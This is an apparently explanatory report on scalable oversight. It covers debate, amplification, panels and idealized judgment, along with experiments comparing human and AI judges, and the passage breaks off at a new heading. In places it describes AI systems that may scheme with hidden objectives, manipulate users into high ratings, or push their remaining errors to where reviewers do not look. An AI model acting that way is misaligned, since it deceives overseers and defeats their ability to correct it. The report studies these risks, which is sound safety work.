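# Whether indeterminacy of idealized judgment matters in practice for scalable oversight

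## What is idealized judgment, and why would scalable oversight aim at it?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers usually make a language model useful by having people rate or compare its outputs, then training it to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the general problem as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Researchers have proposed several methods for this, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks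 from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

The overseer is the person or group whose judgment supplies the training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much an overseer can do. People can label a photograph themselves, so a system can learn that by imitation. They cannot perform a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. Scalable oversight is for a third kind of task, where a person cannot judge an answer even with an explanation of it, because the question is too complicated or the answer's flaws are too subtle.

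Suppose an AI company's existing model has written the case for deploying a new one, claiming that the new model is very unlikely to be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Ten research papers, also written by AI, support the claim, and a reviewer has to approve or reject the case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a very similar case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They worry that all ten papers might rest on a single assumption about how such models work. If that assumption is wrong, the papers fail together, and a reviewer who counted them as separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. They class such assessments as fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree, unlike crisp tasks such as checking a proof.

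### Why not train on approval?

If the company trains the existing model on the reviewer's approval, it trains the model to convince her. When she catches a mistake, she marks the document down, and training makes that sort of mistake rarer. Mistakes she misses don't lower the rating, and those that make the case look stronger raise it. After enough rounds, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the remaining errors cluster where reviewers are least likely to look. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

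The same thing can happen with a whole society's approval. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) takes user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. It may be a good one until a system starts to maximize it, when the system may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The new model either is scheming or is not, but the company can turn that fact into a training signal only by deploying the model where it could do serious harm and watching what happens. In most fields, people can be wrong for a while without disaster because later experiments expose the mistake, but here the mistake could be discovered after a catastrophe. The training signal therefore has to come from somebody's judgment of the evidence.

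Designers have mostly chosen to aim at the judgment the overseer would make if she were in a better position than she is now. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell list problems that make people's direct answers unreliable, including bias, missing expertise and too little capacity to think through a large question. They suggest that alignment could be defined as the answer a person would give if she had been shown her biases, had all the world's knowledge to hand and could think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. It appeals because it keeps people's standards without their limitations. A reviewer who would approve the safety assessment today might reject it if she had spotted the shared assumption, and the company would much rather train on that rejection.

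An overseer's idealized judgment is the verdict she would give in the better position, and an idealization procedure is a rule for getting her there. A rule is needed because nobody has unlimited time or knowledge, and nobody could follow the instruction "remove the limitations" as it stands. Irving and Askell themselves say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists choosing a suitable target and verifying that a method comes close to it among the fundamental challenges for scalable oversight.

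### Five ways to improve the overseer's position

The most ordinary procedure is longer individual study. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans uses "slow judgment" for judgment that requires long chains of reasoning, experiments or conversations with experts, and considers an agent that picks whichever action would earn the most approval after it. The reviewer would get three months instead of an afternoon to read all ten papers, rerun the experiments she doubts, call people who know the methods, and write down a verdict. Nobody can spend three months on every training example, so a developer would have to collect a modest number of slow verdicts and train a model to predict the rest. The extra study changes what the reviewer knows and how many steps of an argument she can work through, but not her starting assumptions or her sense of what counts as good evidence.

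With AI assistance, she still has only the afternoon, but she also has a helper. In the simplest version, which Bowman and colleagues tried, a person chats with a language model she knows is unreliable. She can question it to check its consistency, sample several answers to the same query, and combine the findings herself. More elaborate versions train a second model as a critic to raise points relevant to her rating, and people supervise the critic with the same kind of assistance. Assistance changes what she can find out and, perhaps more importantly, where she looks, but she still decides alone what to believe. Nothing in a plain conversation rewards the assistant for raising the one fact that would invalidate the assessment, and if the assistant is a copy of the model that wrote the document, it may have the same blind spots.

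Debate makes finding that fact somebody's job. It is a game between two AI systems with a human judge, and Irving and colleagues set it out in five steps:

1. Both systems see a question, such as "Is the new model safe to deploy?"
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
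5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each system for winning.

Suppose one debater argues for deployment and the other against. The one arguing against claims that all ten papers depend on the same assumption. Its opponent replies that the fourth paper does not. The first debater then quotes the paragraph of the fourth paper that it says relies on the assumption, and the reviewer only has to decide whether that paragraph does. A small question like this, which a human answers directly at the end of a debate or a decomposition, is a leaf judgment. The debaters never lay out everything relevant to the decision. But if both are strong and each has chosen its best line of argument, the path they took is evidence about the paths they skipped, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who had the better opening.

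In arithmetic, a leaf judgment can settle a much larger claim. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below a million and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater splits that half, the opponent points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality.

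Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If H answers a question q directly, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a system may propose an answer x for H to check, the question becomes whether there is an x that makes H(q, x) true, and the class grows to NP. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y, which is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This result assumes a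 judge that applies its criterion without fail. With human judges, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter and which experimenters have begun to test.

Debate changes which considerations reach the reviewer but not how she weighs them. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by what they already believe rather than by its logic. They also worry about conclusions that draw on many strands of evidence, since a debate follows only one strand to the end. A debater can summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, which works perfectly when the strands combine by something as simple as addition. They are not sure it works in other cases, and ten papers that share a hidden assumption are such a case, because their evidence can't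 simply be added up.

Amplification, the fourth procedure, in effect gives the overseer copies of herself. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human expert and an untrained AI system. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to the system, and composes an answer from its replies. Developers train the system to predict her composed answers, and she repeats the process with the improved system. At first the replies are useless, so she can answer only what she could have answered alone. Once the system has learned those simple answers, she can give it the simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which the system then learns to answer too. At every stage the expert with the system's help is modestly better than the system alone, so the system keeps training on answers better than its own. If all goes well, it ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially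 large team of copies of the expert.

For the safety assessment, one copy of the reviewer might ask how likely the shared assumption is to be true, and another might ask whether the fourth paper needs it. If each copy gets one day and ten subquestions, and the tree runs three levels below the top, 1,111 copies do 1,111 days of work in total, though none works for longer than a day.

If the tree grows without limit, the result is what Christiano calls HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person who can consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. His essay *implementing our considered judgment* formalizes a closely related idea. Let J be an oracle that answers any question, and let R[J] be the answers a person would give after a few days' work on each question with J to consult. If J = R[J], further reflection of this kind changes nothing, and J is that person's considered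 judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such J if its answers can be partly random. There may be several, because a chain of subquestions can lead back to where it began, as when a chess position recurs, and the loop can support more than one answer, including a wrong one.

Amplification vastly increases the amount of thinking but keeps the same person at every node. Christiano and colleagues state that the training goal exists only in how the human combines the subanswers, which usually takes both facts and value judgments. In the essay, Christiano also raises the awkward objection that a 4-year-old with the same oracle would probably reach conclusions about political economy no better than the child's snap reaction. He replies that adults know to ask how they should approach a question, and that a few days gives them time to use the answer. He thinks this has a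 good chance of putting them past a threshold the child has not reached. That is easy to accept for chess or mathematics, but we can only hope it is true for safety assessments.

The last procedure replaces the single overseer with a panel that deliberates. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method. In its usual form, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers, repeating this for several rounds. Irving and colleagues suggest a cruder version for debates, a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. A panel reduces the influence of any one member's quirks, and deliberation exposes members to objections they had not thought of. Neither removes biases that all the members share. Whoever convenes the panel must also decide who sits on it and how to combine their opinions into one verdict.

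### The choice inside every protocol

A developer who adopts a protocol has picked one of these procedures, or a mixture, perhaps without describing it that way. Irving's later post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes the choice unusually clear. It describes a computation M, typically a large tree, that consults a human H at its leaves. Running M in full would be impractical, so debate serves as a shortcut to its result, M(H). The design of M determines when to consult the human, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges. M is effectively an idealization procedure, and the claim that the protocol is safe is a claim about M(H). If H is systematically wrong about something, M has to avoid the error by consulting H on different questions, and a different M might fail to avoid it.

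Even within a single protocol, there are different ways to idealize the overseer's judgment. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* contrasts two overseers for amplification. One reads whatever she can in between fifteen minutes and a day. The other sees only inputs from a small finite set of perhaps a hundred million possibilities, equivalent to about ten words of English. The tight limit is for security, because a corrupting argument that reached one copy of the overseer could spread to the rest. But it also excludes anything a person can understand only by looking at the whole. Both versions aim at what the overseer would want, but that phrase is defined by repeating the procedure, so it means something different in each.

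Irving and colleagues point out that debate and amplification correspond to two definitions of the same class, PSPACE, one through games and the other through recursion, so they expect the two to have similar capabilities. But this correspondence concerns which problems the procedures can solve, and does not imply that the same fallible reviewer would reach the same conclusion with both. There is also no established basis in the literature for preferring one procedure, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate against its main alternatives for AI agents in production. Once in use, the trained model usually answers directly, without a debate or a tree of copies, so the procedure is no longer visible.

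So the company has to choose which version of its reviewer's judgment to train on. It could use what she would conclude after three months alone with the ten papers, after an afternoon with an assistant, or after a debate that narrowed to one paragraph. It could also use the verdict of a thousand copies of her, or of a panel of twelve. These methods might give different verdicts on the same document.

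## When is idealized judgment indeterminate, and when does that make a practical difference?

Suppose the reviewer rejects the safety assessment after three months alone with the ten papers, but approves it after judging a debate about it. What the company should do depends on why the verdicts differ. She might have been tired on the day of the debate. The debate might have skipped something she found in her second month of reading. The papers might contain too little information to settle the matter. Or there might be no right verdict, in which case the company has to pick one knowing that no later discovery could show it picked wrongly.

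A divergence is an observable difference between the verdicts that two admissible procedures give on the same question. A procedure is admissible if there is no agreed reason to reject it. Nobody would count a verdict the reviewer gave under hypnosis or after one of the debaters bribed her. If she changes her mind between the second and fortieth hours of the same study, nearly everyone would go with the later verdict. The hard cases involve procedures that help her judge better in different ways, like solitary study and debate, where neither is just a longer version of the other.

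### Noise, error, unresolved evidence and indeterminacy

Sometimes the same procedure gives a different verdict when it is run again. This is noise, and AI judges can produce a lot of it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when language models rated the same response ten times each, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score. Some spread was expected, because the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, but not this much. Noise is fairly easy to remove, because a developer can run the procedure ten times and keep the most common verdict. But anyone who compares two procedures after running each of them once can't tell noise from a real difference.

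In a case of error, one procedure misses a fact that another finds, or includes a mistake in reasoning. If the reviewer is given the missing fact, the two verdicts agree. In a case of unresolved evidence, the question has a true answer, but nothing available to any of the procedures settles it. Even reviewers who had read everything and reasoned well would have to wait for an experiment or an event.

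Idealized judgment is indeterminate when two procedures for idealizing it reach different verdicts and only the choice of procedure could settle the difference. Nobody can confirm this directly. A developer could rerun both procedures, give each one the facts the other relied on, and then ask what future observation would decide between them. If the verdicts still differ and nobody can name such an observation, indeterminacy is a reasonable diagnosis, but a fact nobody has thought of could still overturn it.

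Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, similarly separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret a task, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to choose one answer. A rater who thinks that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a comment still has to tick one box. In the paper's model, each comment has a distribution θ over the sets of answers that careful raters would consider reasonable. A matrix E gives the probabilities of rater error, and a matrix F gives the probabilities of picking each answer from a set. The votes that a developer sees are O = F(Eθ).

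An even split in O can therefore arise because half the raters are sure that the comment is toxic and half are sure that it isn't, or because all of them think both labels are acceptable and pick at random. The same could happen with idealization procedures. If training requires a single "approve" or "reject", a debate and a panel may appear to disagree when both would have returned "either answer is defensible" if that had been an option.

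### Three questions and four procedures

The verdicts in this table are invented. They show how error, unresolved evidence and indeterminacy might look in practice once the company has removed the noise by running each procedure several times.

| Question | Three months alone | An afternoon with an AI assistant | A debate | A panel of twelve | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
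| Can this function overflow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Error |
| Will this model deceive its users after deployment? | Probably not (5%) | Probably not (10%) | Quite possibly (30%) | No agreement (2% to 50%) | Unresolved evidence |
| Should an assistant give a blunt prognosis? | Yes | Only if the patient asks | Yes | No, it should begin gently | Possibly indeterminacy |

The function finds the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. It stores whole numbers in 32 bits, so the largest it can hold is 2,147,483,647. If both positions are near 1.5 billion, their sum of about 3 billion wraps around to a negative number, and the program looks for an entry that doesn't exist. The assistant tried the function on a few short lists, where it worked. Anyone can check whether the function is correct by running it on the two large positions. Three of the four procedures got it right,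 but the test result doesn't depend on how many did.

Nobody can safely run a test like that on the second question, so the evidence has to come from outside deployment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used public benchmarks and automated auditing tools to study how well AI agents could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in models. According to its limitations section, these measures are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Two careful reviewers could accept every number in such a study and still disagree about how strong the evidence is.

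Even a question with a plain factual answer may have an indeterminate probability, if two procedures weigh the same evidence differently and neither makes an identifiable mistake. Bowkis and colleagues want a safety assessment to give a calibrated probability that the next model is not scheming, so the label the company needs is a number, such as a 5% or 30% chance of scheming. Deployment might eventually reveal whether the model deceives people, but it would not reveal which number was right given the earlier evidence, because things with a 5% chance do happen. With hundreds of similar models, the company could check which procedure's probabilities matched the frequencies, but it has only a few models, and each differs from the last. This is probably the best argument for finding indeterminacy outside ethics, and it applies to the judgments that safety assessments need.

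In the third question, a patient with advanced cancer asks a medical chatbot how long she has to live, and the median survival for people in her condition is eight months. Parts of this are factual, since researchers could find out how much distress a blunt answer causes and whether patients are later glad to have had it. But even if all four procedures took those findings into account, the reviewer would still have to decide for herself how to weigh candour against kindness. The reviewer's answer could also depend on whether she first read accounts by patients whose doctors withheld the prognosis or by patients who heard the number before they were ready.

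### Carlsmith's arguments about values

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) explains why that last kind of disagreement might never go away. His essay, which is about ethics rather than AI training, examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would favour it after some idealization procedure. On this view, her idealized attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than being evidence of a value it has independently of them.

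He contrasts people with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its software. Anyone could make Clippy smarter and better informed, then check that the contents of the slot hadn't changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits that the procedure is supposed to turn into coherent values. So nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved the values they started with.

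One of Carlsmith's arguments concerns path dependence. He imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. It is unclear whether her idealized self should read it, because she would call the effect brainwashing beforehand and insight afterwards. Requiring her to read everything eventually doesn't help if the order of reading changes what she ends up valuing.

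Order can affect factual judgment too. A programmer who has just read twenty clean files may skim the twenty-first and miss an overflow bug. But whether the code overflows doesn't depend on the order in which she reads the files, so if two orders lead her to different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. Path dependence in this case is a reason to worry about her reliability, but not a reason to think the question lacks an answer.

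Carlsmith also argues that full information does not resolve conflicts between values. One of his characters, Giovanni, believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ in any morally relevant way. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs, and he can't determine which by learning more facts about suits and children. To reach reflective equilibrium, he would still have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition.

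This argument fails where there is an independent truth, because full information would include the answer. People who lack full information still have to weigh simplicity against fit with the data, but they can see which weightings have led to accurate predictions. Carlsmith considers using those weightings in ethics, and asks why standards justified by their accuracy should apply where there is nothing to be accurate about. They clearly should apply to a technical question, though how much they help depends on how closely it resembles the questions people have tested them on. Forecasting the behaviour of a new kind of AI system may not resemble those questions much.

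Choosing an idealization procedure also leads to a regress. If a person chooses it using her present attitudes, she may be as conflicted about procedures as about everything else. A group that is split over voting rules can't resolve the split by voting under the best rule. If she uses her idealized attitudes, she already needs a procedure for idealizing them. She could stop somewhere, for instance with ten copies of herself thinking for a thousand years and another ten checking each step, but Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. He compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

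Someone with an independent standard can stop checking a procedure once it is accurate enough. Carlsmith takes an example from the philosopher David Enoch, for whom the ideal judge of the time is someone whose judgment tracks the time. A person who doubts her watch can compare it with another clock and doesn't need an endless series of inspectors. The regress therefore doesn't show that there is indeterminacy about the time, or about overflows. It is still a practical problem for the deceptive model, because no independent check is available before deployment.

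Carlsmith argues that it is too weak a test to accept any procedure that people endorse after going through it. Someone who brainwashed a person into maximizing paperclips could probably make her grateful for the brainwashing too. Endorsement can also mislead on factual questions, although there other people can check the answer for themselves. If an orator convinces his listeners that two plus two is five, they may well think that he reasoned with them fairly, and their endorsement is worth nothing as evidence. A reviewer persuaded by a debate will often also believe that the debate was fair, so a developer should give her endorsement little weight on any kind of question.

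None of the four arguments therefore establishes indeterminacy where an independent truth exists, though a practical problem remains wherever the company can't learn that truth before it has to decide. For values, the arguments remove the reasons for assuming that different procedures agree, but they don't show that the procedures disagree. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes both possibilities. On one of its six positions, each person's reflection converges even though there are no facts about what everyone should value. On another, a person's reflection diverges, and the result might depend on whether they drank a cup of coffee first. When Wei Dai raised the list in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Carlsmith replied that how sensitive reflection is to such details is an empirical question, and guessed that it is fairly sensitive. He also thinks people may be able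 to tolerate a good deal of this sensitivity.

### What is the label supposed to track?

In the same comments, Wei Dai considers defining what people should believe about mathematics and science as whatever idealized versions of them would believe. He finds this unattractive now that there are more direct and less circular accounts, though it might have been a good interim philosophy when people were much more confused about those subjects. He suggests that idealized values may be a similar placeholder until people understand morality better. Carlsmith replies that he used to think along those lines, because idealizing seemed like the best available option under several theories of ethics, but he has become sceptical that "just do your idealization procedure" picks out anything well defined.

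Wei Dai's comparison seems right for mathematics, where a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether an ideal mathematician would accept it. She would accept it because she would follow the proof, and if she rejected a valid proof, she would be wrong.

A company training an AI system can treat idealized judgment either way. Suppose it wants the system to predict whether new models will deceive people, and uses the reviewer's verdict after three months as the best available estimate of the truth. If the debate gives the opposite verdict, one of the two is wrong, even if no one can yet tell which. The company can look for missing facts, improve the debate, and hope to find out later which procedure does better.

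Now suppose the company defines the correct answer as what the reviewer would conclude on reflection. The three-month verdict and the debate verdict come from different kinds of reflection, and the definition doesn't specify which kind to use, so the training label is left undetermined. The debate may have missed a paragraph in the fourth paper, or the reviewer may have read the papers in an unlucky order, but if the target is only her reflective verdict, both verdicts are correct regardless of why they differ.

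If someone notices that the debate missed an important paragraph, the company can say the procedure wasn't ideal and throw out its verdict. But that reason for rejecting the debate depends on what the paragraph says and whether it bears on the model, which is an appeal to the truth. A company that won't make such an appeal has to use another procedure to decide which verdict is better, and is back in Carlsmith's regress. If nobody notices the paragraph, both procedures remain admissible, and to the company an error that nobody can find looks much the same as indeterminacy.

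The literature on oversight mixes two targets: the judgment a person would reach under ideal conditions, and the correct answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for feedback as good as that of a human who understood all of an AI system's reasons for an output and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision." Unlimited reflection is an idealization, while "correct" suggests that there is a right answer for the reflection to find. Bowkis and colleagues write of systematic and undetected errors, which makes sense only if judgments can be mistaken. Christiano, by contrast, defines a person's considered judgment only by a procedure, as its fixed point.

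Training works the same way whichever of these aims the developer has, because it moves the model towards labels that some procedure produced. A developer who cares only about truth must still choose a procedure, and the model will learn that procedure's mistakes along with what it gets right. The choice of aim matters more to the people running the training, since it determines whether they should respond to a divergence by investigating or by making a decision that investigation can't settle.

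### When does a divergence matter?

Even a large divergence between admissible procedures can be harmless. It matters in practice only if the procedures give different verdicts, the difference changes a training label or a decision, and abstaining or waiting would have significant drawbacks.

Suppose the company will deploy a model only if the probability of scheming is below 1%. If one procedure gives 0.2% and another gives 0.6%, the estimates differ by a factor of three, but the company deploys either way. If the second gives 3%, the choice of procedure determines whether the company deploys. Training often uses comparisons between two outputs, which can also hide differences. A reviewer who scores two reports 7 and 4 after long study, and 5 and 3 after a debate, produces the same label both times because the first report scores higher.

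Guerdan and colleagues give an example in which the treatment of disagreement changed a decision. They had five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity and asked which one a developer should choose as an automated judge. The usual method, which compares each model with a single "correct" human rating per comment, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. Forcing one label on an ambiguous item can therefore lead to a worse choice of judge. The 34% figure depends on their own measure of performance, however, and the result is weak evidence about code, because one would expect people's values to differ on toxicity.

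The drawbacks of waiting also vary a lot. With the overflow, waiting means spending a minute on a test. The medical chatbot can often avoid the general question by asking the patient what she wants to know, though a patient who has already asked for a number may find that evasive. Physicists took a long time to reject the luminiferous aether, a medium that most of them in the nineteenth century believed carried light, but the delay did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues recount that it took Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to make physicists abandon it.

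The company can wait in two ways with the deceptive model, and both have drawbacks. It can hold the model back and lose business to competitors, possibly without learning anything new about how the model would behave outside its tests. Or it can deploy the model and watch, at the risk of the catastrophe that the assessment was supposed to prevent. During training, it has the milder option of dropping every question on which its procedures disagree, but the resulting system would have had no practice on the questions where good judgment was hardest to obtain.

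### The confined view and the pervasive view

On the confined view, admissible procedures diverge mainly on contested values and rarely on factual or technical questions. The view predicts that if these procedures get reasonable resources and a developer averages out the noise, they will give the same labels on nearly all questions that have true answers. It also predicts that sharing facts will usually resolve the remaining differences on those questions. Most divergences that change a decision and cannot wait will then be about values, as in the prognosis case.

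To refute the confined view, researchers would need a large sample of technical questions not chosen for being controversial. They would run well-resourced procedures several times each and share facts between them. If the procedures still gave different labels about as often as they do on questions of value, the view would be false. A few persistent disagreements would not refute it, because it allows for exceptions.

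The pervasive view holds that once tasks exceed what humans can verify, divergence is common on all kinds of questions, including technical ones, and often changes labels and decisions. The view would be refuted if procedures as different as long study, debate and a panel agreed almost unanimously on technical tasks that the judges cannot verify. Agreement about the overflow would not count against the view, because anyone can check it.

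The two views are compatible when people can verify the answers, but they conflict over technical questions that people can't verify, such as whether a model will deceive its users. Evidence would be most useful on those questions. Both views are claims about how often verdicts differ, and neither requires that the questions lack determinate answers. A defender of the pervasive view could accept that every technical question has a true answer but argue that this is little help to a company that has to choose a label today.

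Nobody seems to defend either view in full. Carlsmith's arguments and Wei Dai's comparison with mathematics fit the confined view, but neither writer says how often oversight procedures would disagree. Bowkis and colleagues come closest to the pervasive view. They point out that current protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and they expect that some subtasks will still require difficult judgments on which experts disagree. They still think breaking up a task is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say it is an open question how far that holds in alignment research.

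But they mainly fear error, and shared error makes verdicts agree. If the reviewer, her assistant, both debaters and the whole panel accept the assumption behind the ten papers, they will all approve the assessment. Because their verdicts don't diverge, the case will count in favour of the confined view, even though the company may still deploy a model that is scheming.

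## Do different procedures agree when the answer can be checked?

The best case for the confined view starts with questions that anyone can check, such as whether the function can overflow. Suppose the company improves each of its procedures in a different way, without coordinating the changes. The assistant learns to try long lists as well as short ones, the debaters get more turns, and the panel gains a member who knows about integer limits. Each change makes its procedure more likely to conclude that the function can overflow, because that is the correct answer. Procedures for judging a contested value may have no common answer to converge on as they improve.

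A little arithmetic makes this precise. Suppose two procedures answer the same yes-or-no questions, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares they get wrong. They differ only where exactly one of them is wrong, so the share d on which they differ satisfies

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d ≤ e₁ + e₂.

If one procedure is wrong on 2% of the questions and the other on 3%, they disagree on at most 5%, no matter how different their methods are. As both error rates approach zero, the rate of disagreement must too.

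This argument is valid for accurate procedures, but it supports much weaker conclusions about procedures that are merely improving. Two procedures that are each right half the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 50% of questions. If both improve to 60%, they agree on 52%, and at 90% they agree on 82%. Agreement can also fall as procedures improve. If two procedures make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on everything, but if one then corrects a tenth of its answers, they disagree on that tenth. How much the argument should reassure the company therefore depends on how accurate realistic procedures are, which experimenters have measured on questions whose answers they already knew.

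### Debate, consultancy, votes and discussion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten related pairs of narrower statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement is that humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. One narrower true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and its false partner is that the government only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed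 will tend to pick the false narrower statement.

The researchers analysed the judgments of 507 people, recruited online and told not to look anything up. Roughly half began with the false general belief. In the basic debate condition, each person chose between two narrow statements, read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants were assigned to consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argued for an assigned statement, true or false, and the participant could ask it questions.

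A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Two more groups judged a debate and then discussed it, one with other participants for three to ten minutes and the other with two AI models that took opposite sides. The researchers also calculated how votes would have turned out by sorting people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three. They counted the votes once equally and once weighted by each person's confidence.

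| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of three after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
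| Confidence-weighted vote of three after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the basic debate and the two votes produced statistically significant gains. In the basic debate, 21% of people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy produced slightly more switches away from the truth than towards it.

The final accuracies are hard to compare. The people who read debates happened to start ten percentage points below the people who had consultancies, so debate had more room to help. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a final difference of 9 percentage points between the two procedures, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24. The advantage of voting is also partly arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right about 61% of the time,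 so counting votes could explain most of the increase from 57.6% to 62.5%. The two ways of counting differed by only two groups, with 45 and 47 correct out of 72.

Still, all of these procedures were far less accurate than they would need to be for the argument from checkability to guarantee much agreement. If the weighted vote and consultancy kept their measured accuracies on a common set of questions, they would give different labels on at least 16% of them, and on about half if their errors were unrelated. A developer who trained on one procedure's verdicts would have a rather different dataset from one who trained on the other's, even though the researchers had the true answers on file.

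These differences come from both noise and errors that someone with the right reference book could correct. The amount of noise is unknown because most participants judged only one debate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread among AI judges on expert-level science questions. It compares debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers who have given different answers try to find the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the exchange. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with debate, which implies different verdicts on at least 13% of the same questions. The questions were unusually hard because the study focused on cases where the advisers initially disagreed. The study also assumed that the advisers were honest. A judge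 who trusts the advisers' agreement will be wrong whenever both settle on the same wrong answer.

### AI judges that read the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models, collecting more than 75,000 decisions. Most of the models started far above the human judges because they could already answer many of the questions, but debate made some more accurate and others less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap between these two judges grew from half a point to more than eleven points. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

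The researchers then instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic, so that the judges would start from opposed positions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after debate when it held the true belief, and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the false one. Both versions judged the same debates, so they must have reached opposite verdicts in at least 85% of them. Reading the arguments pushed their accuracy slightly further apart.

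Consultancy brought the two versions closer together, at 75% and 21% correct, but overall accuracy didn't improve, because the adviser talked one version out of more correct answers than it talked the other into. A company that preferred whichever procedure reduced disagreement would have chosen consultancy here for a bad reason.

Other models reacted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the false beliefs, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate. The instructions may also make the results harder to interpret, because they asked models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were good enough. When a model kept its answer, it could sometimes have been following the first instruction.

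When panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussed a debate and had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels in which two of the three copies had been given the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority usually adopted the majority's answer, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

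A developer who saw only the consensus couldn't tell whether three copies of a model had found the answer or changed their answers to match each other.

### Do judges with opposed beliefs end up together?

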